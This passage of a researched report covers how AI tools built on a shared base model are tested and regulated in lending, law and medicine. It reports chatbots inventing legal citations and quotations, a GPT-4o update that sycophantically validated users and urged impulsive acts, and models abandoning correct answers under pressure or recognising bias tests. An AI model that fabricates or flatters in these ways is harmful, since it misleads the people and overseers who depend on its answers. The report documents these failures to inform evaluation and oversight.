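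The details of third-party risk management come from guidance that the three agencies issued in 2023, while the other duties rest on statutes and regulations. Hiring a supplier does not reduce the bank's responsibility for any of these duties. But M's developer supplies the product builder rather than the bank, so the bank's questions usually reach the developer through the builder, if at all.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers loans to businesses as well as to individuals. Under its regulations, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must describe the factors it actually considered. Saying that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score isn't enough. A business with revenue above $1 million generally has to ask for the reasons in writing.

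As in medicine, M's explanation of a decision may be convincing but inaccurate. The bank therefore needs a record of what the committee relied on, because it cannot reconstruct this by asking M afterwards.

The duty also works as a partial test. If the software fetches the wrong accounts and the committee refuses a healthy company, the company might read the reasons and object that the figures are out of date. But if old accounts make a failing company look healthy, as in the earlier example, the company gets its loan and has no reason to complain, so the bank may not discover the mistake until repayments stop.

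### The British approach

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, each of a bank's senior managers is personally accountable for the parts of the business listed in their written statement of responsibilities, and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches there. If the memo assistant misleads the credit committee, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, can ask the manager responsible for lending what they did to prevent it.

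The Consumer Duty also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, but it would seldom apply to a loan to a sizeable company. Operational resilience rules require a firm to identify its important services, decide how long customers could tolerate an interruption, and test whether it could recover within that time.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so a bank would find it harder to exclude a written memo than under the American wording.

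The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. His review, published on 6 July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, concludes that the existing rules are broadly sound but will come under strain as people hand more decisions to AI. He describes five roles for the human:

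- **Operator:** the person uses AI as a tool.
- **Collaborator:** the person and the AI plan and act together.
- **Consultant:** the AI recommends and the person decides.
- **Approver:** the AI prepares an action and the person authorises it.
- **Observer:** the AI acts within set limits while the person monitors the results.

Mills finds that the Senior Managers Regime works well in the first three roles. Oversight becomes harder when people only approve what the AI has prepared, and when people only observe, a manager may struggle to show meaningful control. No firm that responded asked for a different system of accountability, but firms wanted to know what counts as reasonable steps.

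The memo assistant belongs at the Consultant stage if the committee actually weighs its draft. A committee with 40 memos to get through in an afternoon may be closer to an Approver, even with the same software and written procedures. So the bank would need to check how people use the memos as well as whether the memos are accurate. One simple way is to record how often the committee departs from the draft's conclusion, and why.

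### What firm-by-firm supervision misses

AI strains operational resilience much earlier on Mills's scale, even when people use it only as a tool, because many firms depend on a few suppliers. Firms told the review they rely on a core group of American models and a handful of large cloud companies.

Mills identifies three risks that one firm's controls cannot deal with alone. A fault, outage or security breach at one model provider could affect every firm that uses it. Firms with similar models might also make similar decisions, such as withdrawing credit from the same group of customers at the same time. And regulators may not know how concentrated the supply is until something goes wrong.

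Suppose ten banks buy memo assistants from ten product builders, and all ten products run on M. A new version of M writes slightly more favourable memos about property developers. Each bank compares the new memos with the old, finds a small difference and accepts it. Each bank's supervisor sees that the bank has tested its software. But developers can now borrow more easily across the market, and if property prices later fall, all ten banks will have made the same mistake.

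This prediction is hard to test while regulators cannot see which firms use which models, but it depends only on firms sharing a supplier and letting its output affect their decisions. Mills's second recommendation is that the FCA consider coordinating more closely with other British authorities and with regulators abroad. He also suggests that the authorities share and rehearse a plan for AI incidents that affect several firms. The Treasury can already place critical suppliers under direct oversight, but Mills notes that this power covers only systemic problems.

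### Chatbots outside the perimeter

The first recommendation in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) concerns people who ask a general chatbot about money. Drawing on a survey of more than 5,000 UK financial services consumers, the review reports that about 26% trust such tools for financial advice.

In Britain, a firm needs FCA authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, such as advising on investments, as a business. Regulated advice generally means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, and general information does not count. A chatbot can move from general information to regulated advice within a conversation, for example when someone asks how pensions work, mentions their age, salary and debts, and then asks what they should do.

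Regulated firms told Mills that the rules prevent them from offering similar personal help, while AI companies can have comparable influence without the same obligations. The rules can therefore restrict firms that offer customers a route to compensation more than firms that don't. Mills also notes that only about 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, and that many others may get better help from a chatbot than they had before.

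He recommends that the FCA consider reviewing the use of general-purpose language models outside the perimeter within three to six months, or by early January 2027. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave both as they are.

The FCA responded on 19 October in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. It was building six of the seven recommendations into current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA says general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. Rusu asked the providers of general tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", but set no deadline.

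Many users misunderstand how they are protected when they use AI for financial information. The FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. EconoTimes reports that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) gives 40% for young investors. In a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% correctly said they would have no formal recourse after advice from a general-purpose tool.

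A disclaimer could correct that belief, but it would not improve the advice, compensate anyone who lost money by following it, or require the developer to test it. Rusu proposes that major incident reports should cover significant AI failures and near misses. This could do more to address shared faults if the FCA compares reports from firms that use the same model.

On the same day, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples cover testing results across different groups of customers, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruption, but introduce no new requirements. Grice reports that Rusu's examples of poor practice included tools with no defined need, tools that exclude vulnerable consumers and tools with overstated capabilities.

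The FCA addressed AI agents on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they build it or buy it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in normal conditions and under stress.

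Technology companies may need authorisation themselves if their agents make payments, arrange credit or give financial advice. Parliament decides which activities need authorisation, so calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it. The company that built the memo assistant can probably sell it to banks without authorisation, because the banks make the loans. But the company might need permission for credit broking if it used M to build an agent that finds loans for sole traders. Stan (2026) notes in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the personal context a language model carries can make these legal questions harder.

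### Testing the credit memo

Suppose a bank with offices in New York and London lends $20 million after reading a favourable memo based on last year's accounts, and the borrower fails. Examiners in New York could ask whether the bank's lending controls were unsafe and whether it had supervised its supplier properly, but they could not fault it for departing from the 2026 guidance. Regulators in London would also ask which senior manager was responsible and what that person had done to prevent the error. Neither group would normally start with M's developer.

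The bank therefore has good reason to test the assistant even though neither country prescribes the tests. It might begin with a public benchmark such as Finance Agent, which is run by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models independently of their developers. The first version, released in 2025, had 537 questions of the kind a junior financial analyst might face, and models had to research the answers in company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly, and later models have done better.

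A high score would suggest that M can find and use figures in long financial documents. But many of the bank's borrowers are private companies that file nothing with the Commission, and their accounts may arrive as poor scans. The benchmark leaves out the bank's lending policy and the product builder's retrieval software. It also does not measure whether a credit committee makes better decisions with the memos than without them.

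The bank has to test those things itself. It could put accounts from two different years in a borrower's file and check which set the assistant uses. It could also have an analyst tell the assistant that a correct memo is too harsh, without offering new facts. If the assistant then softens its conclusion, the bank has found a fault that matters to its lending.

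## Who tests the AI tools that lawyers use?

A company can sell a legal research tool in the United States or England without showing any regulator that it works. Law has no equivalent of the FDA's device clearance, and examiners don't routinely ask law firms how they validated their software, as they might ask banks. The rules apply instead to the lawyer, who must be competent, keep clients' information confidential, supervise the people and tools that contribute to the work, and be honest with the court. If the product builder chooses not to test M's research tool, testing is left to the law firm.

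### What lawyers have to check

The American Bar Association writes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which most states have adapted into binding rules. Its Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion issued in July 2024, explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. According to the opinion, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but doesn't have to become an expert in AI. Some tools learn from what users enter and may reveal it to others, so a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before giving such a tool confidential information, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. The firm's managers must set clear policies on AI, and anyone who files a document with a court must first check its citations.

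How much checking an answer needs depends on the tool and the task, according to a passage of the ABA's opinion quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The ABA accepts that a tool built for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good reason from experience to trust it. In one of its examples, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of a large number of contracts can check a sample of the summaries against the contracts and, if they are accurate, rely on the tool for the rest.

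That is a small product-level evaluation, and a firm could do the same with M's research tool. But even if 50 sample answers contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). The result would also apply only to work that resembles the sample, and only to the version of M that the firm tested. Like the bank, the firm may never hear that the developer has replaced that version.

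Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, finds the bar associations' guidance generally sound but written for firms with more staff than most. A large firm can ask its security team to review the vendor and its general counsel to draft the policy, while a lawyer who practises alone has to do both. That lawyer can still look up every case in an answer, but is unlikely to be able to measure how often the tool is wrong.

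Bar associations and courts have since added to this guidance. Colorado was the first US jurisdiction to adopt AI-specific amendments to its ethics rules, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct*, and Rhode Island amended its own in June 2026. California's proposals are stricter than the ABA's sliding scale because they would require lawyers to verify every AI output. In May, LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) described them as far from final. The proposals would change only the official comments on the rules, according to Daily Journal's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (2026).

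Courts have focused mostly on citations. Since 1 June 2026, lawyers in New York's state courts have had to make sure that their filings contain no fictitious material generated by AI, though they don't have to disclose that they used it (New York State Bar Association, 2026). Florida adopted its own rule in May. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, drafted a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but later dropped it. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) explains that existing rules already required accurate filings.

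The newest guidance deals with AI agents. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline for systems with authority to act. Under a proposed Florida Bar opinion, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. A committee will vote on the opinion in the week of 7 December 2026, and the final vote would probably follow in the spring, according to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026).

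Ethics rules bind lawyers, and court rules bind lawyers and the parties to a case. Even if these rules became stricter, they wouldn't require a product builder or M's developer to test anything.

### How courts find the failures

When a lawyer does not check an AI tool's output, the other side or the judge may. The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawsuit in New York against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited seven cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real judge from Elrod's court as a member of the panel. A lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it had answered yes. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and found bad faith, partly because the lawyers had made misleading statements after the court questioned the citations.

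England's High Court dealt with two similar cases together in June 2025. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a barrister acting for a homeless man against a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had used AI for the research, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators.

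The barrister in *Ayinde* denied that AI had produced her citations. The judges saw two possibilities: she had knowingly cited false cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, so they did not have to establish which had happened. (They decided against starting contempt proceedings.)

Invented cases are fairly easy to catch, because a search for the name finds nothing. Elrod writes that the problem is now often false quotations from real cases. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer appointed to defend a man in a drug case had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. The lawyer then spent six hours working on CoCounsel's draft. The finished brief cited only real authorities, but three of its quotations were false, and it described a decision that had upheld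 a longer sentence as one that had reversed it.

The judges removed the lawyer from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent their opinion to the bodies that could discipline him. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The judges also warned that lawyers need to know a tool's weaknesses even if it comes from a trusted legal technology provider. This warning is in tension with the ABA's suggestion that legal tools may need less checking. A lawyer who followed that suggestion with CoCounsel could have ended up in the same position.

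A New Mexico court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT invented police testimony, The Jerusalem Post reported in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The lawyer needed to compare the brief with the trial record, because checking citations alone would not have prevented the error.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026. Of those, 1,492 were in the United States, where Vaquill counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025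 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These figures cannot show whether the tools are getting worse, because more lawyers now use AI, more judges look for its mistakes, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many errors went unnoticed. Many entries record a warning rather than a punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers.

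### Why the fault is seldom traced to a model

The database has a column for the AI tool. For the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found:

| Tool recorded | Entries |
|---|---|
| "Implied", with no tool named | 321 |
| "Unidentified" | 145 |
| ChatGPT or a GPT model | About 57 |
| Products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel | Roughly 30 to 40 |
| Claude | 14 |
| Copilot | 6 |
| Gemini | 5 |
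| Perplexity | 3 |

Some entries name more than one tool, but 466 entries (79%) don't identify any. ChatGPT is named most often, but it is also the most widely used chatbot, so the table doesn't show which tool makes the most mistakes.

Courts don't record which AI tool was used because they rarely need to know. When considering a penalty, a judge asks whether the person who signed the document made a reasonable effort to check it. A quotation that appears nowhere in the cited case is usually enough to show that they didn't, whichever program wrote it. The tool's developer isn't a party to the case and has no reason to volunteer information. The lawyer may not have kept their questions and the tool's answers, and the same question may produce a different answer a month later.

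Lawyers facing a penalty are also unreliable witnesses. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", then named six sources, two of them generative AI products. The judges searched the free databases on her list, did not find the quotations there, and concluded that she had used AI to write much or all of the brief. They fined her $2,500 without establishing which product had generated the errors.

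Even when a court knows which product a lawyer used, it does not identify the base model. The *Farris* judges named CoCounsel but did not mention the model behind it. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports of harm from AI, lists Thomson Reuters among the developers involved in *Farris* and otherwise refers only to "large language model developers". If base model M tends to invent quotations, ten judges could penalise ten lawyers who used ten different products without ever learning that all the products used M.

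Courts also see only a small part of a lawyer's work. In the earlier example, an associate used M's research tool on a question of Scots law, and the answer went straight to the client, so no opponent or judge would check it. The client might not discover the mistake until a deal fails years later, if at all. A brief can also pass every citation check while leaving out the best case for its own side.

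### Independent tests of legal tools

Outside researchers have tested a few legal products. The best-known study, *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues, appeared in a journal in 2025 but tested products from 2024. The researchers wrote 202 questions, which included ordinary research questions, questions that depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, requests for a simple fact about a case, and questions with a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

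By that definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, did so on about 43%. Retrieval appeared to reduce hallucinations but did not eliminate them, although some vendors had advertised their products as hallucination-free. The definition covers much more than invented cases like those in *Mata*. It also counts a real case cited for a point it doesn't support, so the results do not mean that a third of Westlaw's answers contained invented cases.

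In June 2026, the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still reported that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. The products and their underlying models have changed a great deal since 2024, so this range is now better treated as a historical figure than as a current estimate.

Vals AI, which also runs the finance benchmark described earlier, published more recent results in October 2025. It developed 200 questions about US law with help from large law firms and put them to ChatGPT, three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of practising lawyers. According to Ryan Scott of the news site Legal Cheek, the graders considered whether each answer was correct, supported by valid sources and clear enough to send to a client.

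LawNext reported that all four AI products scored higher than the lawyers and within four points of one another, with Counsel Stack first. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* (2025) notes that the legal products' main advantage was in their sources, where they scored six points more than ChatGPT. So on routine questions, a general model may already supply most of the ability, and the legal product may mainly add better evidence for the answer, which matters to a lawyer who has to check it. But Vals used different questions and scoring from Magesh and colleagues, so comparing their results can't show how much the tools improved.

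The report also leaves out the products that many firms would most want to compare. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to participate but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The objection has some merit. Vals asked each question once, with no follow-up, and Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) points out that this excluded features that might have improved the answers. Still, legal vendors can withdraw from an evaluation because they dislike the test, which a company seeking FDA clearance for a medical device can't do.

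A firm considering M's research tool therefore has to run its own trial. It could start with questions its lawyers have already researched by hand, which would reveal both cases the tool misses and cases it invents. Software can compare every quotation with the text of the cited decision, an easy check that would have caught the false quotations in *Farris*. The firm could ask about Scots law and see whether the tool warns that the question is outside its coverage. Like the bank, the firm could also check whether M abandons a correct answer when someone objects. If it does, the tool might then find or invent authority for the opposite view, and the lawyer would receive a well-referenced note supporting the answer they wanted.

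### Chatbots and the unlicensed practice of law

Someone who asks a general chatbot for legal help has no lawyer to check the answer. US states generally allow people to represent themselves but forbid unlicensed people from practising law for others. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes one of the first cases about whether a chatbot's developer breaks such a law when the chatbot drafts legal documents.

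Nippon Life, an insurer, alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release prevented her from reopening the claim. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and ChatGPT agreed. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 court filings. Nippon says it found an invented citation in them. If this account is right, the trouble began with ChatGPT's readiness to agree, which was like M's.

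An Illinois statute from the 1800s bars unlicensed people from practising law. Another, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services. The 1917 statute seems to fit the case better, but Nippon did not rely on it. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice". It also argues that a system that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent required for Nippon's claims under general liability law, which are for interfering with the settlement and assisting an abuse of the courts. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

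A victory for Nippon would not create a quality standard for legal chatbots, because licensing laws control who may give legal advice, not how good it is. A chatbot could break these laws even if its answers were perfect.

Consumer protection law comes closer to requiring a test. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in February 2025, the company paid $193,000 and may not make such claims without evidence. But this approach depends on what a company promises, and the developer of a general chatbot can avoid promising anything about law.

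The best argument against strict limits is that many people have no lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. For a tenant who has a week to answer an eviction notice, a chatbot that is right most of the time may be far better than nothing. Two studies cited by Kalish found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people who represent themselves, so a ban would take away help that many already use. Another argument is that licensing laws have protected lawyers' business as well as the public. According to Kalish, the early laws were meant to protect litigants from incompetent representatives, but later ones arose when corporations began to compete with lawyers.

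Dela Torre's case is a weak example of that argument because, according to Nippon, she had a lawyer whose advice was correct. Bad filings also burden opponents and courts, who did not choose the chatbot. Chatbot users may also lose protections that a lawyer's clients have. According to Levenfeld Pearlstein's *AI in Legal Practice* (2026), a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that lawyer–client privilege did not protect material a defendant had generated on an AI platform, because the platform expressly disclaimed confidentiality. The Florida Bar's proposed opinion would have lawyers warn their clients about this risk.

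In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a "regulatory sandbox", which let approved businesses offer legal services through nonlawyers or software if they reported data on their services and on complaints. Such reporting could show how often users are harmed, which neither licensing laws nor court sanctions measure. It suits a company that sells legal help but is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because the developer would first have to identify which of the chatbot's millions of conversations were about law.

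## Which failures come from the base model and appear in several sectors?

The failures shared by products built on M include associations M learned from its training data, invented facts, a tendency to agree with the user, and errors in the systems that run M. A product builder can work around some of these failures but can't remove their causes.

### Learned associations and invented facts

M learned from text that people wrote, so it picked up their prejudices and outdated beliefs along with their knowledge. *Same child, different risk* cites a study by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial language models repeated discredited medical claims about race. A product builder can attach a current guideline to each question, which may correct the answer. But the old belief is still in M and may affect answers to questions the guideline doesn't cover.

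The builder can also remove information before it reaches M. The memo assistant could delete a business owner's name from the accounts, although M might still infer something about the owner from an address. The triage product can remove less, because it needs a patient's age and sex to interpret symptoms.

M can invent facts when it lacks the information for a correct answer, because it can still produce a plausible one. At the law firm it might invent a case, and at the bank a figure that appears nowhere in the accounts. M may also accept someone else's false statement. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted one fabricated medical detail into otherwise ordinary emergency cases. GPT-5 repeated or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding one instruction reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

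A builder can prevent many failures by adding a sentence to the system prompt, though about one run in 13 still went wrong. Automatic checks of quotations and figures catch some of the remaining errors, but they miss unsupported conclusions drawn from correct figures.

### The habit of agreeing

During post-training, developers can accidentally teach a model to please users if the ratings they use partly reflect what users enjoy reading.

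OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case in detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept excessive agreement in check. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

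OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured excessive agreement, and the company released the update. It watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the excessive agreement, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

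The user trial was a poor way to catch this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. A hospital that judged its triage product by patient satisfaction could miss the fault for the same reason.

OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence that the update reached other companies' products. If M's developer released a similar update, a product builder could add a firmer instruction, or go back to the previous version if it was still available, but could not change what the developer had rewarded in training.

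Specialist models can be more likely than general-purpose ones to drop a correct answer when a user disagrees. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes EchoBench, a test in which a confident user contradicts a model about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Models built for medicine, such as LLaVA-Med, did so more than 95% of the time, though some of them were failing to follow instructions rather than responding to the user's pressure. Models changed their answers most often when the user claimed to be a senior doctor. The general-purpose models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may change their answers less often.

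A builder can replace some of M's decisions with fixed rules. The triage product could tell anyone who reports chest pain to call an ambulance, whatever they say afterwards. Such rules only cover dangers that the builder listed in advance, and this one would send many people with indigestion to hospital. It is also hard to imagine a similar rule for judging whether a company's debts look manageable.

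### Faults on the developer's servers

M can give worse answers even if nobody retrains it. Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had "intermittently degraded" Claude's answers between August and early September 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected in the worst hour.

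Users noticed the faults first, and Anthropic admitted that its own staff had missed them for too long. The bugs overlapped and had different symptoms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

Intermittent faults are particularly hard for a deployer to recognise. If an analyst at the bank received a strange memo and ran the request again, the second attempt would probably reach a healthy server and return a normal memo. The analyst might blame the scanned accounts and forget about it. A product builder has a better chance of noticing the fault, because it can ask M the same questions every day and compare the scores. It could also keep a second supplier ready. But a small drop in quality may look like ordinary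 variation, and only the developer can repair the servers.

Similar complaints can also come from changes to the products built around a model. In early 2026, users again reported that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in its own products, mainly the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The API was unaffected, so builders who called it directly would not have had these faults. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company took over a week to find the bug even though it could inspect every layer.

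| Fault | What the product builder can do | What it needs the developer to do |
|---|---|---|
| Learned associations | Remove personal details, attach guidelines, compare answers for different groups | Change the training |
| Invented facts | Add retrieval, check quotations and figures | Train M to admit what it doesn't know |
| Agreement with the user | Instruct M to hold its position, use fixed rules for known dangers | Change what post-training rewards |
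| Server faults | Repeat fixed questions, keep a second supplier | Find and repair the fault |

### Demographic bias in medicine, lending and everyday advice

Researchers have studied learned associations across several sectors mainly by looking for demographic bias. They usually borrow a method from hiring studies, in which economists sent employers identical CVs under different names. With a language model, they can change one detail about a person and ask the same question thousands of times.

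In the main medical study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. They repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

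The differences had no clinical basis. More urgent care isn't always a disadvantage for the patient, but an unnecessary mental health referral can lead doctors to investigate the wrong cause.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, ran a similar experiment on mortgages. They took 1,000 real American loan applications and made six versions of each, pairing three different credit scores with a Black or a white applicant. GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each of the 6,000 applications and at what interest rate. It approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended rates 0.35 points higher. The approval gap grew to 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores. They found similar patterns in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

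Lenders would not normally tell an underwriting system an applicant's race, so these figures overstate what a real bank would see. In slides on the same study, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report the effects of subtler signals. Names that people associate with Black Americans lowered the approval rate by 1.3 points and raised the interest rate by 0.10 points. Cities with large Black populations had no significant effect on approval but raised the interest rate by 0.06 points.

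In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) tested everyday chatbot advice, such as how much to offer for a used car or what salary to offer a new employee. They ran 42 prompts with each of 40 names 100 times, which produced 168,000 answers from GPT-4. Names associated with Black women received the worst outcomes overall, and other models showed similar patterns. In most scenarios the gap disappeared when the prompt included a relevant number, such as the car's estimated value. Descriptions in words had mixed effects and sometimes widened the gap.

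This suggests that a product builder should give M relevant figures wherever it can, though figures don't always remove the gap. The mortgage prompts already contained the borrower's income, credit score and debts, and the gaps remained. Perhaps a number removes the gap only when it nearly settles the answer, as a car's market value does and an income doesn't.

### Prompts against bias and tests of newer models

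Bowen and colleagues also told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", which eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates by about 60%. Such prompts have been less effective with other models and tasks. In the medical study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small open-weight models on real mortgage applications, changing the borrower's neighbourhood from mostly white to mostly minority. Instructions against bias did not consistently reduce the disparities and sometimes increased them. When a model refused both versions of an application, it tended to give more reasons, and different ones, for the minority neighbourhood. This happened even in a model with almost no gap in its decisions. A bank that compared only approval rates would miss this difference, even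 though American lenders must give accurate reasons when they refuse credit. The instructions also widened the gap in how often the models gave "Other" as a reason, and an applicant given that reason has nothing specific to dispute.

Tests of more recent models have produced conflicting results. When Omar and colleagues repeated their medical test on GPT-5 with 500 cases, they found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for several LGBTQIA+ groups in every case, while GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

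Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less demographic bias. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, consumer credit and emergency triage. The models rated, ranked and made yes-or-no decisions on cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In the rankings, the order in which a model read the candidates mattered about as much as any demographic difference, or more.

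Their result is reassuring, but the study had only 12 profiles in each field and used names as its only signal. Its least sensitive comparisons could miss differences smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the 1.3-point gap that Bowen and colleagues found for names would be well below that. The models also tended to recognise obvious tests. When asked to explain in their own words what a set of identical applications with different names was for, they identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

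Vohra and Ravikiran took their profiles from *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tested AI agents in the same three fields and found differences in 4 of 34 comparisons. A clinician who reviewed its triage cases objected to the yes-or-no format, because triage decides who is treated first and doesn't reject anyone. Experts agreed with the benchmark's expected answers for 92% of the lending cases but only 67% of the triage cases. A test that suits one sector can work poorly in another, even with the same model.

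The format of the question may explain part of the disagreement. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 answers, the models tended to choose names that were older, more popular and more often held by white people. But the models had to choose a name, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their rankings. A preference that appears in a forced choice may not affect a loan decision when the model also has the applicant's accounts.

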